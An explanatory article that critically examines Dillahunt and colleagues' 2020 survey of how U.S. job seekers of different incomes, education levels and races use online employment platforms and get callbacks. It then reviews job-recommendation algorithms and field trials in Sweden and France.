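# Tawanna Dillahunt's survey of how U.S. job seekers use online employment platforms

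## What did the survey ask, and whom?

Most U.S. job seekers now do at least part of their search online, where they browse listings on Indeed, keep LinkedIn profiles, ask about openings on Facebook and apply on company websites. Dillahunt, Israni and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Use of Online Platforms for Employment*, asked 768 of these job seekers which sites they used, what they used them for and whether employers called them back. All five authors worked at the University of Michigan and published the study at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

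Tawanna Dillahunt, who led the study, moved from the University of Michigan to Vanderbilt University in fall 2026. She describes her earlier work as developing digital tools for communities facing economic challenges, mostly in southeastern Michigan. In 2017 the National Science Foundation gave her $499,729 to improve such tools for job seekers. In the University of Michigan School of Information's announcement, *Dillahunt grant to improve digital employment tools for the underserved* (2017), she argued that employers save money by automating recruitment while people with poor internet access or few digital skills are put at a disadvantage.

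### What earlier studies left open

Pew Research Center had already found in 2015 that 54% of adults nationally had looked for job information online, but it did not break the searches down by site. The closest look at particular sites came from Wheeler and Dillahunt's *Navigating the Job Search as a Low-Resourced Job Seeker* (2018). They interviewed 11 people in and around Detroit who had looked for work in the previous six months. All 11 were Black, none had a four-year degree, and their median income in 2016 was below $15,000.

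Wheeler and Dillahunt divided the search into four stages: hearing about a job, finding out what it is like, applying, and getting the offer. Websites helped mostly with the first stage. Eight of the 11 interviewees talked about using Indeed, and seven had used Facebook to find job-related information, though only one used LinkedIn. Ten still heard about openings by word of mouth. The internet helped them very little after they applied. Only one woman had found jobs she wanted through online tools, and she already had work and a wide circle of contacts. Another interviewee thought that online forms made a personal referral matter more, because so many people could now apply for the same opening. Wheeler and Dillahunt concluded that technology amplifies the advantages people already have and does not make up for the ones they lack.

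That is a plausible reading, but 11 interviews in one metropolitan area cannot show whether the pattern holds elsewhere. Nor did Wheeler and Dillahunt interview anyone with a high income, so they had no comparison group. The 2020 survey was meant to supply both the numbers and the comparison. Dillahunt and colleagues set four research questions:

1. Which platforms do job seekers use?
2. Which platforms do they use for which parts of the search?
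3. Which search strategies do they follow, and which of these go with good outcomes?
4. How does platform use relate to the support that people feel they have from others?

They then asked how the answers to all four vary with race, income, education and location.

### Recruiting the respondents

Qualtrics, a survey company, supplied the respondents from a panel of people who sign up to take surveys they qualify for. Each respondent earned $5. The survey went to 1,797 panelists between April 28 and May 10, 2020. Qualtrics removed incomplete, invalid and suspiciously fast responses, which left 776. The researchers removed eight more for reasons such as contradictory answers, implausible numbers of job offers, or signs that the person lived abroad. They analysed the remaining 768, about 43% of those invited.

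The questionnaire had 71 questions and took 26 minutes on average, though one person who apparently left the browser open for more than 29 hours inflated that figure. The fastest respondent took about two and a half minutes, which is very quick even though people who used few platforms had fewer follow-up questions to answer. The authors do not say whether they kept that response.

Participants had to be adults who were looking for work and were not students. Dillahunt and colleagues had designed the survey well before the COVID-19 lockdowns, so they excluded people who had been out of work for less than three months and whose jobs the pandemic had recently affected. They also excluded anyone who had not used social media to look for work.

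The researchers recruited extra people with household incomes under $30,000 a year, a group that is often hard to reach with surveys. This lower-income group made up 377 of the respondents (49.1%). Another 194 had middle incomes ($30,000 to $75,000), 182 had higher incomes (above $75,000), and 15 preferred not to say. About 60% of respondents were women, 69.5% were white, and the average age was just under 41. Roughly two thirds were unemployed. The others included self-employed and underemployed people, so "job seeker" here covers people who already had some work.

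The extra recruiting makes the lower-income group large enough to study, but the paper describes no weighting to bring the income groups back to their real proportions. An average over all 768 people is therefore not an estimate for American job seekers as a whole. Comparisons between income groups are less affected.

### Platforms, phases and strategies

The questionnaire covered ten platforms: Facebook, Facebook Groups, Twitter, Instagram, YouTube, LinkedIn, CareerBuilder, Indeed, question-and-answer sites, and company websites. The researchers drew the list from press articles, a study of recruiters' use of social media, and earlier research on job seekers. They left out Monster, a large job board, because they thought it similar to Indeed and found Indeed more inclusive. Respondents could add other sites, and the most common additions were ZipRecruiter (24 people) and Monster (18).

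People who often used one of the first five platforms tended to use the other four often too. The correlations were 0.73 or higher, on a scale where 1 means that two measures rise and fall in perfect step. Dillahunt and colleagues therefore merged the five into a single variable for most of their models, called non-career social media here because none of the five began as a job site. The question-and-answer category mixes Glassdoor, where employees review their employers and people can also apply for jobs, with Quora and Reddit, which are general discussion sites, so a finding about the category could be due to Glassdoor alone.

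Respondents first marked which platforms they had used in their job search over the past three months, and then which of nine job-search behaviors they had carried out. They then reported how often they used each marked platform for each marked behavior, such as how often they used Facebook to explore careers.

Following earlier research, the authors sorted the nine behaviors into two phases. The preparatory phase consists of exploring careers, searching for openings, finding information about jobs, advertising one's skills and reflecting on the search. In the active phase, people apply for jobs and seek advice, referrals or training. People move back and forth between the phases.

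Strategy differs from phase, since two people can do the same things with different plans. *Job-search strategies and reemployment quality* (Koen, Klehe and colleagues, 2010) defines the three strategies in the survey. An exploratory searcher gathers information from many sources and stays open to whatever turns up. A focused searcher settles on top choices early and applies only for jobs that fit. A haphazard searcher works by trial and error, switching tactics without a reason.

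The 2020 survey measured all three strategies with 11 statements, such as "My approach to gathering job-related information could be described as random." Respondents rated their agreement from 1 to 5. Their score for each strategy was the average of those ratings, so a person could score high on more than one. The statements come from an established scale, which Koen and colleagues used in its original 16-item form. In *Evaluating a job search strategy model of fit perceptions*, a study of 720 unemployed people in Ghana, the items again fell into three groups, which is some evidence that the scale measures three distinct things. Dillahunt and colleagues do not explain why they used only 11 of the 16 items.

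The researchers measured success by callbacks, which are employers' responses to applications and don't necessarily lead to jobs. The period covered is the past six months in the methods section but the past 60 days in the results section, and nothing in the paper shows which is right. For their main analysis, the researchers used only whether a respondent had received any callbacks, so one counted the same as twenty.

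The survey measured perceived social support with 11 items from a standard scale of the 1980s, scored from 1 to 4. One item asks whether the respondent could call someone for a ride if stranded ten miles from home. The items concern help in general, and none of the examples in the paper mentions finding work.

### How the researchers scored platform use

The frequencies had to become a single number for each person and platform. The researchers turned each answer into an approximate number of uses per month: 1 for once a month or less, 2 for a few times a month, 4 for once a week, 10 for a few times a week and 30 for daily. They then took the mean:

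$$U = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_m}{m}$$

Each $f$ is the code for one behavior, and $m$ is the number of behaviors for which the person used the platform. The calculation excludes behaviors marked "never".

Suppose a woman searches Indeed for openings every day, applies through it a few times a week and looks there for advice once a month. Her score is (30 + 10 + 1)/3, or about 13.7. If she stops looking for advice, her score rises by almost half, to (30 + 10)/2 = 20, even though she uses Indeed less.

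$U$ measures how often people use a platform for the things they use it for, not their total use. Adding an occasional purpose to a regular one lowers a person's score. If higher-income people use a site for more purposes, including some only now and then, comparing scores between income groups will understate how much more they use it overall.

For each phase, Dillahunt and her coauthors also calculated a platform's popularity, which is the share of respondents who used it in that phase, and its frequency, which is the average score among those users. A platform with few users can still have a high frequency if those users visit it often.

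### Reading the statistics

Most of the survey's results come from regression models, which estimate how an outcome changes with one variable while the other variables in the model stay fixed. The coefficient is the size of that change. Income enters the models in steps of $10,000, so a coefficient of 0.5 in a model of LinkedIn use would mean that the score is higher by half a use per month for every extra $10,000 of income.

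For callbacks, a yes-or-no outcome, the authors report odds ratios. An odds ratio is the factor by which the odds multiply when a variable rises by one unit. For example, an odds ratio of 1.5 raises a 50% chance (even odds) to 60% (odds of three to two), not to 75%, as it would if the ratio applied to probabilities.

Some models include an interaction term, which measures whether the association between two variables depends on a third. For instance, an interaction between income and focused search would mean that the link between focused search and callbacks is stronger at some incomes than at others.

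By the usual convention, a result is statistically significant if a pattern at least that strong would appear less than 5% of the time when no real association exists. The models of platform use alone contain 72 coefficients (six outcomes with twelve variables each), so three or four would meet this threshold by chance even if none of the associations were real. Dillahunt and colleagues acknowledge this problem but did not correct for it, because they regarded the survey as exploratory. That is a reasonable choice, but it means a result just under the threshold deserves little weight. Because they surveyed each person only once, none of the models can establish what caused what.

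### Who is missing

I think requiring respondents to have already used social media in their job search was the most consequential decision in the survey's design.

The screening excludes people who don't use these platforms because they lack access or skill, so the survey can compare users with one another but not with non-users. One man in Wheeler and Dillahunt's study could reach the internet only through a friend, who ran searches for him and reported back. He would almost certainly never have joined an online panel, let alone passed the screening. Dillahunt and colleagues did not count technical skill as a limitation because they were targeting people who already searched with technology. But they also present the survey as a large-scale validation of earlier interview findings, and some of those findings concern people the survey could not reach.

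The company filled its quotas with volunteers, so the panel was not a probability sample, in which every member of the population has a known chance of selection. Significance tests assume something close to random sampling, and volunteers for paid online surveys may differ from other job seekers in ways that no one measured.

Hispanic people were underrepresented, making up 6.4% of respondents (49 people) but 18.5% of the US population. The gap is probably larger relative to job seekers, since Latino unemployment is higher than the national rate. In November 2020 it was 8.4%, compared with 6.7% nationally, according to Dillahunt, Lu and Branche-Wilson (2021), in *The Promises and Perils of Technology for Marginalized Job Seekers*. Only seven respondents were American Indian, too few to support any conclusion about that group.

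The researchers asked Qualtrics for at least 250 people with incomes above $75,000, but they count only 182 in their breakdown of the sample. Even if all 15 people who withheld their income belonged in that group, it would still be more than 50 people short. The paper contains no explanation for this.

The authors wanted to understand job search before the pandemic, and leaving out people who had just been laid off helped with that. But they asked everyone about the past three months, which for someone answering on April 28 began in late January. The first statewide stay-at-home orders came in the second half of March, so well over a third of that period fell under lockdown, when employment centers and libraries were closing and national unemployment was rising to 14.7%. Some of the online searching that respondents reported may have replaced in-person visits.

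## How does platform use differ by income, education and race?

Company websites were the most widely used platform. Of the 768 respondents, 571 had used them in their job search in the three months before the survey, 541 had used Indeed, 453 Facebook and 400 LinkedIn. CareerBuilder (337) and Facebook Groups (333) came next, followed by question-and-answer sites (261), Instagram (219), YouTube (208) and Twitter (186).

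People used these sites mostly to explore careers, search for openings, find out about jobs and apply, and less often for advice, referrals or training. Dillahunt and colleagues found that the platforms were more popular and more frequently used in the preparatory phase than in the active one. Part of the difference in popularity may come from how it was measured, because one behavior is enough to count someone as a user, and the preparatory phase has five behaviors while the active phase has four.

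### Income and education

The paper's appendix lists how many people in each group used each platform, but the percentages beside those counts are shares of the whole sample. LinkedIn's 141 lower-income users appear there as 18.4% and its 137 higher-income users as 17.8%, as if income made no difference. But the survey had more than twice as many lower-income respondents. Dividing each count by the size of its own group gives these rates:

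| Platform | All | Lower income | Middle income | Higher income | High school or less | Some college | College degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company websites | 74% | 68% | 76% | 86% | 62% | 74% | 84% |
| Indeed | 70% | 71% | 76% | 65% | 68% | 73% | 71% |
| Facebook | 59% | 55% | 60% | 66% | 58% | 50% | 65% |
| LinkedIn | 52% | 37% | 59% | 75% | 28% | 39% | 78% |
| CareerBuilder | 44% | 31% | 55% | 60% | 28% | 40% | 58% |
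| Facebook Groups | 43% | 36% | 43% | 58% | 36% | 37% | 53% |
| Question-and-answer sites | 34% | 22% | 41% | 51% | 21% | 28% | 47% |
| Instagram | 29% | 18% | 33% | 46% | 23% | 17% | 39% |
| YouTube | 27% | 20% | 28% | 41% | 25% | 18% | 34% |
| Twitter | 24% | 12% | 29% | 46% | 12% | 12% | 40% |

Higher-income respondents used every platform except Indeed more than other respondents did. On average, they had used six of the ten platforms, compared with five for middle-income respondents and 3.7 for lower-income respondents. They were twice as likely as lower-income respondents to use LinkedIn and four times as likely to use Twitter.

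Indeed was the most widely used platform among lower-income respondents, and LinkedIn was a distant fourth. Indeed was also far more common than LinkedIn in the Detroit interviews.

Some of the paper's wording goes further than these counts support. Dillahunt and her coauthors write that each platform's popularity rises with income, which isn't true of Indeed. They also describe Indeed as neither popular nor frequently used among higher-income respondents, although about two thirds of that group used it. It was unpopular only relative to the other sites those respondents used. They call question-and-answer sites predominantly a high-income tool. Higher-income respondents were more than twice as likely to use these sites, but they made up only 93 of the 261 users.

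The paper also reports that people with some college education used the platforms less than people with either more or less schooling. Dillahunt and her coauthors suggest that associate degrees prepare people for specific jobs, such as nursing, which have their own search channels. In the counts, the dip appears only for Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Use of LinkedIn, CareerBuilder, question-and-answer sites and company websites rises steadily with education, so there is no dip on those platforms for specialized search channels to explain.

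Income and education tend to go together, and the rates above cannot separate them. The regressions try to, while also adjusting for gender, race, age and region. The outcome is the monthly frequency score, and the models appear to count non-users as zero, so a coefficient reflects both whether people use a site and how often. These are the estimates for the four variables with the clearest patterns:

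| Outcome (uses a month) | Per extra $10,000 of income | Per extra year of education | Men compared with women | Per extra year of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 0.425 | 0.773 | 1.80 | −0.058 |
| CareerBuilder | 0.348 | 0.314 | 1.83 | −0.011* |
| Indeed | −0.012* | 0.251* | −0.85* | −0.032* |
| Non-career social media | 0.335 | 0.462 | 3.37 | −0.090 |
| Question-and-answer sites | 0.312 | 0.274 | 0.70* | −0.056 |
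| Company websites | 0.299 | 0.418 | 2.10 | −0.062 |

*\* Not significant at the 5% level.*

LinkedIn has the largest coefficients for both income and education. Four more years of schooling are associated with about three more uses a month, and an extra $60,000 of income is associated with about two and a half more. These differences are large relative to the score of 3.8 for the model's baseline respondent, a white Midwestern woman with average values on the other variables.

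For Indeed, neither coefficient is significant, and all twelve variables together explain essentially none of the variation in use. For LinkedIn, they explain about a fifth of it, so most of the variation has to do with something other than income, schooling, gender, race, age or region.

### Gender and age

Dillahunt and colleagues write that income, education, gender and age strongly predict use of every platform except Indeed. Their estimates support this for income and education. But as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper, gender is not a significant predictor for question-and-answer sites, and age is not significant for CareerBuilder.

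Men's lead was largest on non-career social media. About 44% of men had used Twitter to look for work, compared with 11% of women. Indeed may be the most evenly used of the major sites by income, but women were more likely than men to use it (76% against 62%). The gap didn't show up in the regression, probably because the regression measures frequency of use. If the men who used Indeed visited it more often than the women who did, the two differences would partly cancel out.

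The models fit a straight line to age, with use falling slightly for each additional year. In the counts, however, respondents aged 31 to 50 were more likely than those aged 18 to 30 to use nine of the ten platforms, again with Indeed as the exception. Facebook drew 51% of the youngest group, 68% of the middle group and 47% of the oldest. Income may explain some of this peak, since the models control for it and the counts do not. Still, the authors' summary that younger adults use online platforms more often does not describe the youngest adults in their sample very well.

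### Race

The abstract lists race among the characteristics by which platform use differs. The evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence for income.

The six models each compare five groups (Asian, African American, American Indian, Hispanic and multiracial respondents) with white respondents, giving 30 race coefficients. Two are statistically significant at the 5% level. Multiracial respondents used non-career social media about 3.2 fewer times a month than white respondents, and Hispanic respondents used question-and-answer sites about 2.5 fewer times. If race had no association with platform use, 30 tests would still produce 1.5 such results on average, and two or more about 45% of the time if the tests were independent.

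This is the multiple-comparisons problem. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 30 race results would need a probability below about 0.17%. Judging by their confidence intervals, the multiracial result has a probability of roughly 0.3% and the Hispanic result about 1%, so neither would pass. All five significant income coefficients would remain significant even after correcting for all 72 coefficients in the models.

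No coefficient for African Americans is statistically significant at the 5% level. But the sample included only 86 African Americans and the estimates are imprecise, so the results don't establish that Black and white job seekers behave alike. For LinkedIn, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.9 fewer uses a month by African Americans than by white respondents to 1.5 more.

Some results do suggest that non-white respondents use the platforms less. Of the 30 race coefficients, 26 are negative, meaning less use than among white respondents, and eight pass a looser 10% threshold, where three would be expected by chance. These results are not independent, since every group is compared with the same white respondents and people who use one platform tend to use others. A single test of all the race terms together would have been more informative, but the paper does not report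 one. The paper also includes charts in which white respondents have higher average popularity and frequency scores than non-white respondents as a single group. The charts do not adjust for income, and Black respondents' average income was $7,700 lower than white respondents'.

In the survey's counts, 41% of Black respondents had used Facebook in their job search, compared with 63% of white respondents, a large difference that the paper does not discuss. If Black and white job seekers used Facebook at equal rates, a gap this size would appear in fewer than one sample in 10,000. Income cannot account for much of it, because Facebook use differs by only 11 points between the lower- and higher-income groups. The models could not detect the gap because the authors had merged Facebook with four other sites, and Black respondents were slightly more likely than white respondents to use two of those,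 Instagram and YouTube. Black and white respondents used LinkedIn (50% and 52%) and Indeed (73% and 71%) at nearly the same rates.

### What national surveys found

National surveys found a different pattern by race. In 2001, about 9% of both white and Black people had searched for a job online, compared with fewer than 6% of Hispanic people, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. By 2015, Black adults were more likely than white adults to look for work online. *Searching for Work in the Digital Era* (Smith, 2015) reported on the Pew telephone survey of 2,001 randomly selected adults, in which 60% of Black adults had looked for job information online, compared with 50% of white adults, and 56% had applied for a job online, compared with 43% of white adults. Among social media users, 43% of Black users and 33% of white users had looked for work there.

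Karaoglu, Hargittai and Nguyen (2021) also found that Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to search and apply for jobs online. Stattelman Scanlan's summary, *The Digital Divide in Job Hunting* (2024), suggests that some may expect less discrimination online. The 2021 finding is probably not independent of the Pew result, because the skills that Karaoglu and colleagues measured, such as creating a resume and emailing employers, match Pew's questions, and their bibliography lists the 2015 Pew dataset. *Broadband and Jobs*, a separate study by the Joint Center, a Washington think tank, is better corroboration. It also found that African Americans were more likely than others to look and apply for work online.

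These results are compatible with the 2020 survey because the studies sampled different people. The Pew percentages cover all adults, including those who are retired or have never needed to look for work. A group with higher unemployment will contain a larger share of people who have looked for work online, even if its job seekers are no more likely to use the internet than those in other groups. Pew could not check this directly because it reached only 87 Black adults who had looked for a job in the previous two years, which Smith considered too few to analyze separately.

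The 2020 survey included only people who had already used social media to look for work. If Black job seekers are more likely to do that, as the Pew figures suggest, the survey can't show it. It can only compare which sites online job seekers use and how often.

The same distinction may explain conflicting findings on income. In the raw Pew figures, online job searching rises with income, from 50% of adults in households earning under $30,000 to 62% of those in households earning $75,000 or more. But Karaoglu and her coauthors found that people with higher incomes were less likely to find and apply for jobs online, despite having better internet access and stronger digital skills. Stattelman Scanlan suggests that they may rely more on personal networks and recruiters. If so, fewer well-off people search online, but those who do may use more sites. Dillahunt's survey could observe only people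 who search online, so it is good evidence that the better-off among them use more platforms, but poor evidence that better-off people in general depend more on the internet to find work.

Better-educated people were consistently more likely to use the internet to look for work. Among recent job seekers in the Pew survey, 88% of college graduates had used online resources in their latest search, compared with 69% of people who had never attended college. Karaoglu's team also found that better-educated people were more likely to look for job information online and to use social media in their search.

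*Local Technological Access, Income Disparities, and Job-Seeking in the United States* (Wu, 2024) adds less than its title suggests. It uses the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1997, which has followed 8,984 Americans born between 1980 and 1984 since they were teenagers. Wu reports that people who went online daily were more likely to have looked for a job in the past three months, particularly in 2013 and 2015. But the measure covers internet use for any purpose, so someone who streams films every day and looks for work only through relatives would count as a frequent user and a job seeker. The study doesn't report which sites people used, and Wu doesn't list race among the predictors for the job-search models.

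### Why do lower-income job seekers use LinkedIn less?

Dillahunt and colleagues argue that people choose platforms they identify with. LinkedIn invites its users to "make the most of your professional life", and low-income participants in an earlier study said the site was for professionals, a group they did not feel part of. By contrast, people at all income levels used Indeed, which the researchers describe as marketing itself to everyone. CareerBuilder, which they also class as a site for professionals, has an income gap much like LinkedIn's.

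The explanation is plausible, but the survey did not test it. The paper reports no questions about how respondents saw LinkedIn or why they avoided it.

An image problem at LinkedIn cannot explain the income gaps on Twitter and Instagram, which don't market themselves to professionals. Lower-income respondents were far less likely than higher-income respondents to use either site for job search. The gap was 34 percentage points for Twitter, nearly as wide as LinkedIn's 38, and Instagram use rose from 18% in the lower-income group to 46% in the higher-income group. These gaps don't simply reflect who has an account. Pew Research Center's *Who uses Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn* reports general use among U.S. adults, and there Instagram's share rises only from 35% in households under $30,000 to 47% in those above $75,000, while Facebook's is 70% in both. Higher-income job seekers seem to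 turn more of the sites they already use into job-search tools.

Pew Research Center found that 12% of adults in the lowest income group used LinkedIn, compared with 50% in the highest, so the divide exists well beyond job seekers. Marketing could still add to this general pattern. The racial part of the argument has less support. Dillahunt and her coauthors cite research in which awareness of income inequality made people see Black and white Americans as competitors, and they suggest that some sites may encourage similar "us versus them" thinking. But Black and white respondents used LinkedIn at nearly the same rate, as did Black and white adults nationally (27% and 29%).

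A simpler possibility is that LinkedIn has fewer of the jobs that lower-income people are looking for. Someone who wants warehouse or kitchen work may ignore the site without feeling excluded by it. The large education coefficient fits this explanation and the paper's equally well, since many professional jobs require a degree. Comparing people with different incomes who were looking for the same kind of job would help distinguish the two explanations, but the models include no measure of occupation.

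## Who gets callbacks, and who benefits from algorithmic matching?

Respondents with higher incomes were more likely to have heard back from an employer, and so were people who searched broadly or with clear goals. Dillahunt and colleagues found this with a model that predicts whether someone received at least one callback. Its main estimates are:

| Variable | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
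|---|---|---|
| Income, per extra $10,000 | 1.065 | 1.012 to 1.121 |
| Exploratory strategy, per point | 1.610 | 1.303 to 1.998 |
| Focused strategy, per point | 1.474 | 1.159 to 1.880 |
| Haphazard strategy, per point | 1.150* | 0.977 to 1.353 |
| Education, per extra year | 1.054* | 0.983 to 1.130 |
| Age, per extra year | 0.987 | 0.974 to 0.999 |
| Men compared with women | 1.199* | 0.862 to 1.666 |
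| African American compared with white | 0.895* | 0.545 to 1.470 |

*\* Not significant at the 5% level.*

The paper doesn't give the share of respondents who received a callback. Its coefficients imply that the baseline respondent, again an average white Midwestern woman, has about a 50% chance of a callback if her strategy scores are typical. Her chance would be 62% with one more point of exploratory search, 60% with one more point of focused search, and 59% with an extra $60,000 of income.

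No racial group differed significantly from white respondents, but the confidence intervals are wide. African Americans' odds could be anywhere from 45% lower to 47% higher, so a serious disadvantage could easily have gone undetected.

The link between strategy and callbacks is statistically strong, but it may partly reflect effort. The exploratory score is based partly on agreement with the statement "I tried to get my resume out to as many organizations as possible." People who agree have probably sent more applications, which would bring more callbacks even if each application had the same chance of success. The model doesn't include the number of applications, so it can't separate the effect of strategy from that of effort. The estimate for haphazard search also points toward more callbacks, although earlier offline research linked it to fewer job offers. This could be because people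 who search hard, or who tend to agree with survey statements, score higher on all three scales.

According to the abstract, higher-income job seekers were also more likely to use different strategies, but the difference is tiny. An extra $60,000 of income is associated with a score about 0.11 points higher for exploratory search on the five-point scale, and income has no significant link to the other two strategies. Hispanic respondents scored 0.32 points higher than white respondents on exploratory search, a larger difference that the authors don't discuss.

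### Do the strategies pay off more at higher incomes?

Dillahunt and colleagues then added interactions between income and each strategy, which were 1.079 for exploratory search and 1.127 for focused search. The first figure means that the odds ratio for exploratory search grows by 7.9% with each extra $10,000 of income. Dillahunt and colleagues instead interpret it as a 7.9% increase in the odds of a callback for every extra $10,000 when people adopt the exploratory strategy.

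The model's odds ratios for the two strategies, 1.686 and 1.654, apply to someone with an average income, assuming the authors centered income on the sample mean, as their notes suggest. The average was probably a little under $50,000, so incomes $30,000 below and above it correspond roughly to the lower- and higher-income groups.

| One more point of | $30,000 below average income | Average income | $30,000 above average income |
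|---|---|---|---|
| Exploratory search | odds × 1.3 | odds × 1.7 | odds × 2.1 |
| Focused search | odds × 1.2 | odds × 1.7 | odds × 2.4 |

For someone starting from a 50% chance, scoring one point higher on focused search would correspond to a chance of about 54% at the lower income and 70% at the higher income.

In the same model, the odds ratio for each extra $10,000 of income is close to 1 at typical strategy scores. It rises to about 1.16 for people who score 4 on both exploratory and focused search, and falls to about 0.79 for people who score 2 on both. So the claim that higher-income job seekers get more callbacks mainly describes those who search both broadly and with clear goals. The model also lists an odds ratio of 0.517 for income, which is close to a halving of the odds, but this applies only to someone who scores zero on all three strategies, which is impossible because the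 scores start at 1.

The authors tested six interactions, three with income and three with education. None of the education interactions was significant. Judging by the confidence intervals, the income interaction for focused search would remain significant after a correction for six tests, but the one for exploratory search would not.

### The number of callbacks

A second model, in the paper's appendix, predicts how many callbacks people received. None of the three strategies is a significant predictor, but income is, with about 5% more callbacks for every extra $10,000. Men received about 52% more callbacks than otherwise similar women.

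The two models are hard to reconcile if both cover the whole sample, because moving people from no callbacks to one also raises the average number. A few respondents with very many callbacks could be obscuring the effect, or the second model may include only people who had at least one callback. Dillahunt and colleagues don't say which explanation is correct.

The income interactions also disappear in the second model, but an education interaction appears. One more point of exploratory search is associated with about a third more callbacks for someone with four more years of schooling than average, and about a third fewer for someone with four years less than average. In both models, broad searching seems to help advantaged people more, but the advantage is income in the first and education in the second. I would treat the general pattern as a hypothesis and put little weight on any single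 coefficient.

Whether the callback period was six months or 60 days matters for the income results. A six-month period would have begun in late 2019, so most of it came before the pandemic. A 60-day period would have begun between late February and mid-March 2020, when restaurants, hotels and shops were about to close. If lower-income respondents were applying for more jobs at these businesses, the shutdown could have caused part of the income gap in callbacks.

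Callbacks for different kinds of work are not comparable. Someone who applies to 40 shops and hears back from one counts the same as someone who applies for a single engineering job and gets an interview. The survey did not measure occupation or the number of applications sent, so a higher callback rate could mean that people sent stronger applications, sent more of them, or applied to employers who call more people.

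### Do question-and-answer sites work better than Indeed?

Dillahunt and colleagues suggest that Indeed and LinkedIn "might not be as effective as Q&A platforms." None of their callback models includes platform use, so they did not compare callbacks between users and non-users of these sites.

Their claim combines two correlations. People who used question-and-answer sites more often had higher exploratory scores, and people with higher exploratory scores were more likely to get callbacks. This doesn't show that people who used the sites more often got more callbacks, because two things can each correlate with a third without correlating with each other. It's also uncertain whether using the sites raises exploratory scores, since someone already considering many careers has more reason to read Glassdoor or Reddit.

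Even if the reasoning were sound, it would favor other platforms. The table below applies it to every platform in the survey, using the authors' coefficients for exploratory and focused search. The last column multiplies these through to the odds of a callback. The results show what the argument implies and don't estimate the sites' actual effects.

| Platform | Exploratory points per monthly use | Focused points per monthly use | Implied change in callback odds for ten more uses a month |
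|---|---|---|---|
| Non-career social media | 0.015 | 0.031 | +21% |
| Company websites | 0.020 | 0.011 | +15% |
| Question-and-answer sites | 0.017 | 0.002* | +9% |
| LinkedIn | 0.005* | 0.002* | +3% |
| Indeed | 0.003* | 0.002* | +2% |
| CareerBuilder | 0.003* | −0.012 | −3% |

*\* Not significant at the 5% level.*

Company websites rank slightly above question-and-answer sites on exploratory search alone, and further above them when focused search is included. Facebook and the other non-career sites rank highest. The survey had data on both platform use and callbacks for every respondent, so adding platform use to the callback model would have been a more direct test.

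### How job recommendation works

The survey had no questions about recommendations or rankings, so it can't show who benefits from algorithmic matching. Respondents who used Indeed every day may have followed its suggestions or ignored them. Matching is now a large part of what job sites do. Indeed reports that after it began working with OpenAI's models in 2023, the number of personalized recommendation messages it sent rose from 1 million to 20 million per day.

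Commercial sites rarely publish their algorithms in full, but Le Barbanchon, Hensvik and Rathelot (2023), in *How can AI improve search and matching?*, describe one that they built for Platsbanken, Sweden's largest online job board. It uses collaborative filtering, a method that infers what people like from the behavior of similar people. The system starts with a table of how often each job seeker clicked on each vacancy over the past 30 days. From this it learns 128 numbers for every person and 128 for every vacancy, choosing them so that people and the jobs they click on get matching numbers. The score for person $i$ and vacancy $j$ is

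$$M_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{128} x_{ik}\,y_{jk}$$

where the $x$'s describe the person and the $y$'s the vacancy. The system ranks vacancies by this score, removes those the person has already clicked on, and generates up to ten suggestions. If people who click on warehouse jobs also tend to click on delivery jobs, a newcomer who has looked only at warehouse jobs will start to see delivery jobs.

Unequal use could affect who benefits from such a system. It makes no recommendations to anyone who has clicked on fewer than three vacancies in the past 30 days, so people who rarely go online get none. Someone who clicks only on low-paid jobs, perhaps because better ones seem out of reach, may be shown more low-paid jobs. On a site like LinkedIn, which lower-income respondents used much less than others, an algorithm would also have fewer of their clicks to learn from. These possibilities follow from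 the design, and only experiments can show how much they matter.

Clicks also measure interest in a job, which is different from the chance of getting it. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) used field experiments to build rankings based on a model of what makes job seekers better off. These rankings substantially outperformed existing approaches on the model's own measure of welfare.

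### What the Swedish trial found

Le Barbanchon and colleagues tested their system between April 2021 and March 2022 on 1.9 million users and 605,000 vacancies. They randomly chose half of the users to see recommendations and half of the vacancies to be eligible to be recommended. Randomizing both sides let them check whether people who saw recommendations were taking jobs from people who did not.

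Users clicked on recommended vacancies 44% more often and applied for them 31% more often, but they applied less often for other jobs, and their total applications did not rise significantly. The researchers could follow employment only for users who had registered with the public employment service. Among these users, 60.5% of the control group had earnings in the following months, and recommendations raised that share by 0.4 percentage points.

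The results by group come from a different comparison, of individual user-vacancy pairs. Recommending a vacancy to a user raised their chance of later working there by about 10%. The gain was about 20% for people who had not finished high school and for people who were unemployed at the start. It did not differ significantly between men and women.

The chance that a given person would end up in a given recommended job was only 0.04% to begin with, and much of the gain came from people taking one job instead of another. When Le Barbanchon and colleagues allowed for this, employment in the recommended jobs rose by about 2%. The 20% figure therefore doesn't mean that the employment rate of high-school dropouts rose by a fifth. Another abstract of the study, Le Barbanchon's *How can traditional AI improve search and matching?*, also reports larger effects for less-educated and unemployed people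 but puts the average gain per recommended job at 5%, so the direction of the effects looks more reliable than their size.

Users who saw no recommendations were about 1.5% less likely to get a job that the system was recommending to others. This crowding reduced the overall gain only slightly.

People who searched over a wide area or across many occupations gained most from the recommendations. This resembles the survey's finding on exploratory search, though the Swedish researchers measured breadth from clicks rather than self-reports. But in an earlier experiment by Belot, Kircher and Muller, which suggested new occupations to job seekers, those who had searched narrowly benefited most, so who benefits may depend on what the system recommends.

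### Trials in France and elsewhere

The French results give less reason to expect recommendations to help job seekers in general. For *Targeting Support Using Job Seekers' Biases*, Crépon, Frot and Gaillac (2026) ran a trial with 52,465 people registered with France Travail, the public employment service. They used machine learning to predict which job seekers were pessimists, meaning people who underestimate their chances of finding work, think searching harder would help little and are willing to accept low wages. One intervention recommended occupations close to the one a person was looking for. The other, designed for pessimists, encouraged them to search harder and aim for better-paid jobs in occupations they were already considering.

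Among people with favorable or accurate beliefs, the occupation recommendations raised applications to posted vacancies by 11% and applications to the suggested occupations by 21%, but did not measurably improve their chances of finding work. Pessimists largely ignored the suggested occupations, yet more of them found work. They sent more unsolicited applications to employers, and more of the jobs they got were on fixed-term contracts.

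The motivational messages had clearer benefits. They increased search effort by an average of 0.9 hours a week. Among pessimists who had been searching little, they raised the chance of finding work by 2.9 percentage points. Pessimists who had been willing to accept low wages became 5.3 percentage points more likely to take a job paying more than their original minimum.

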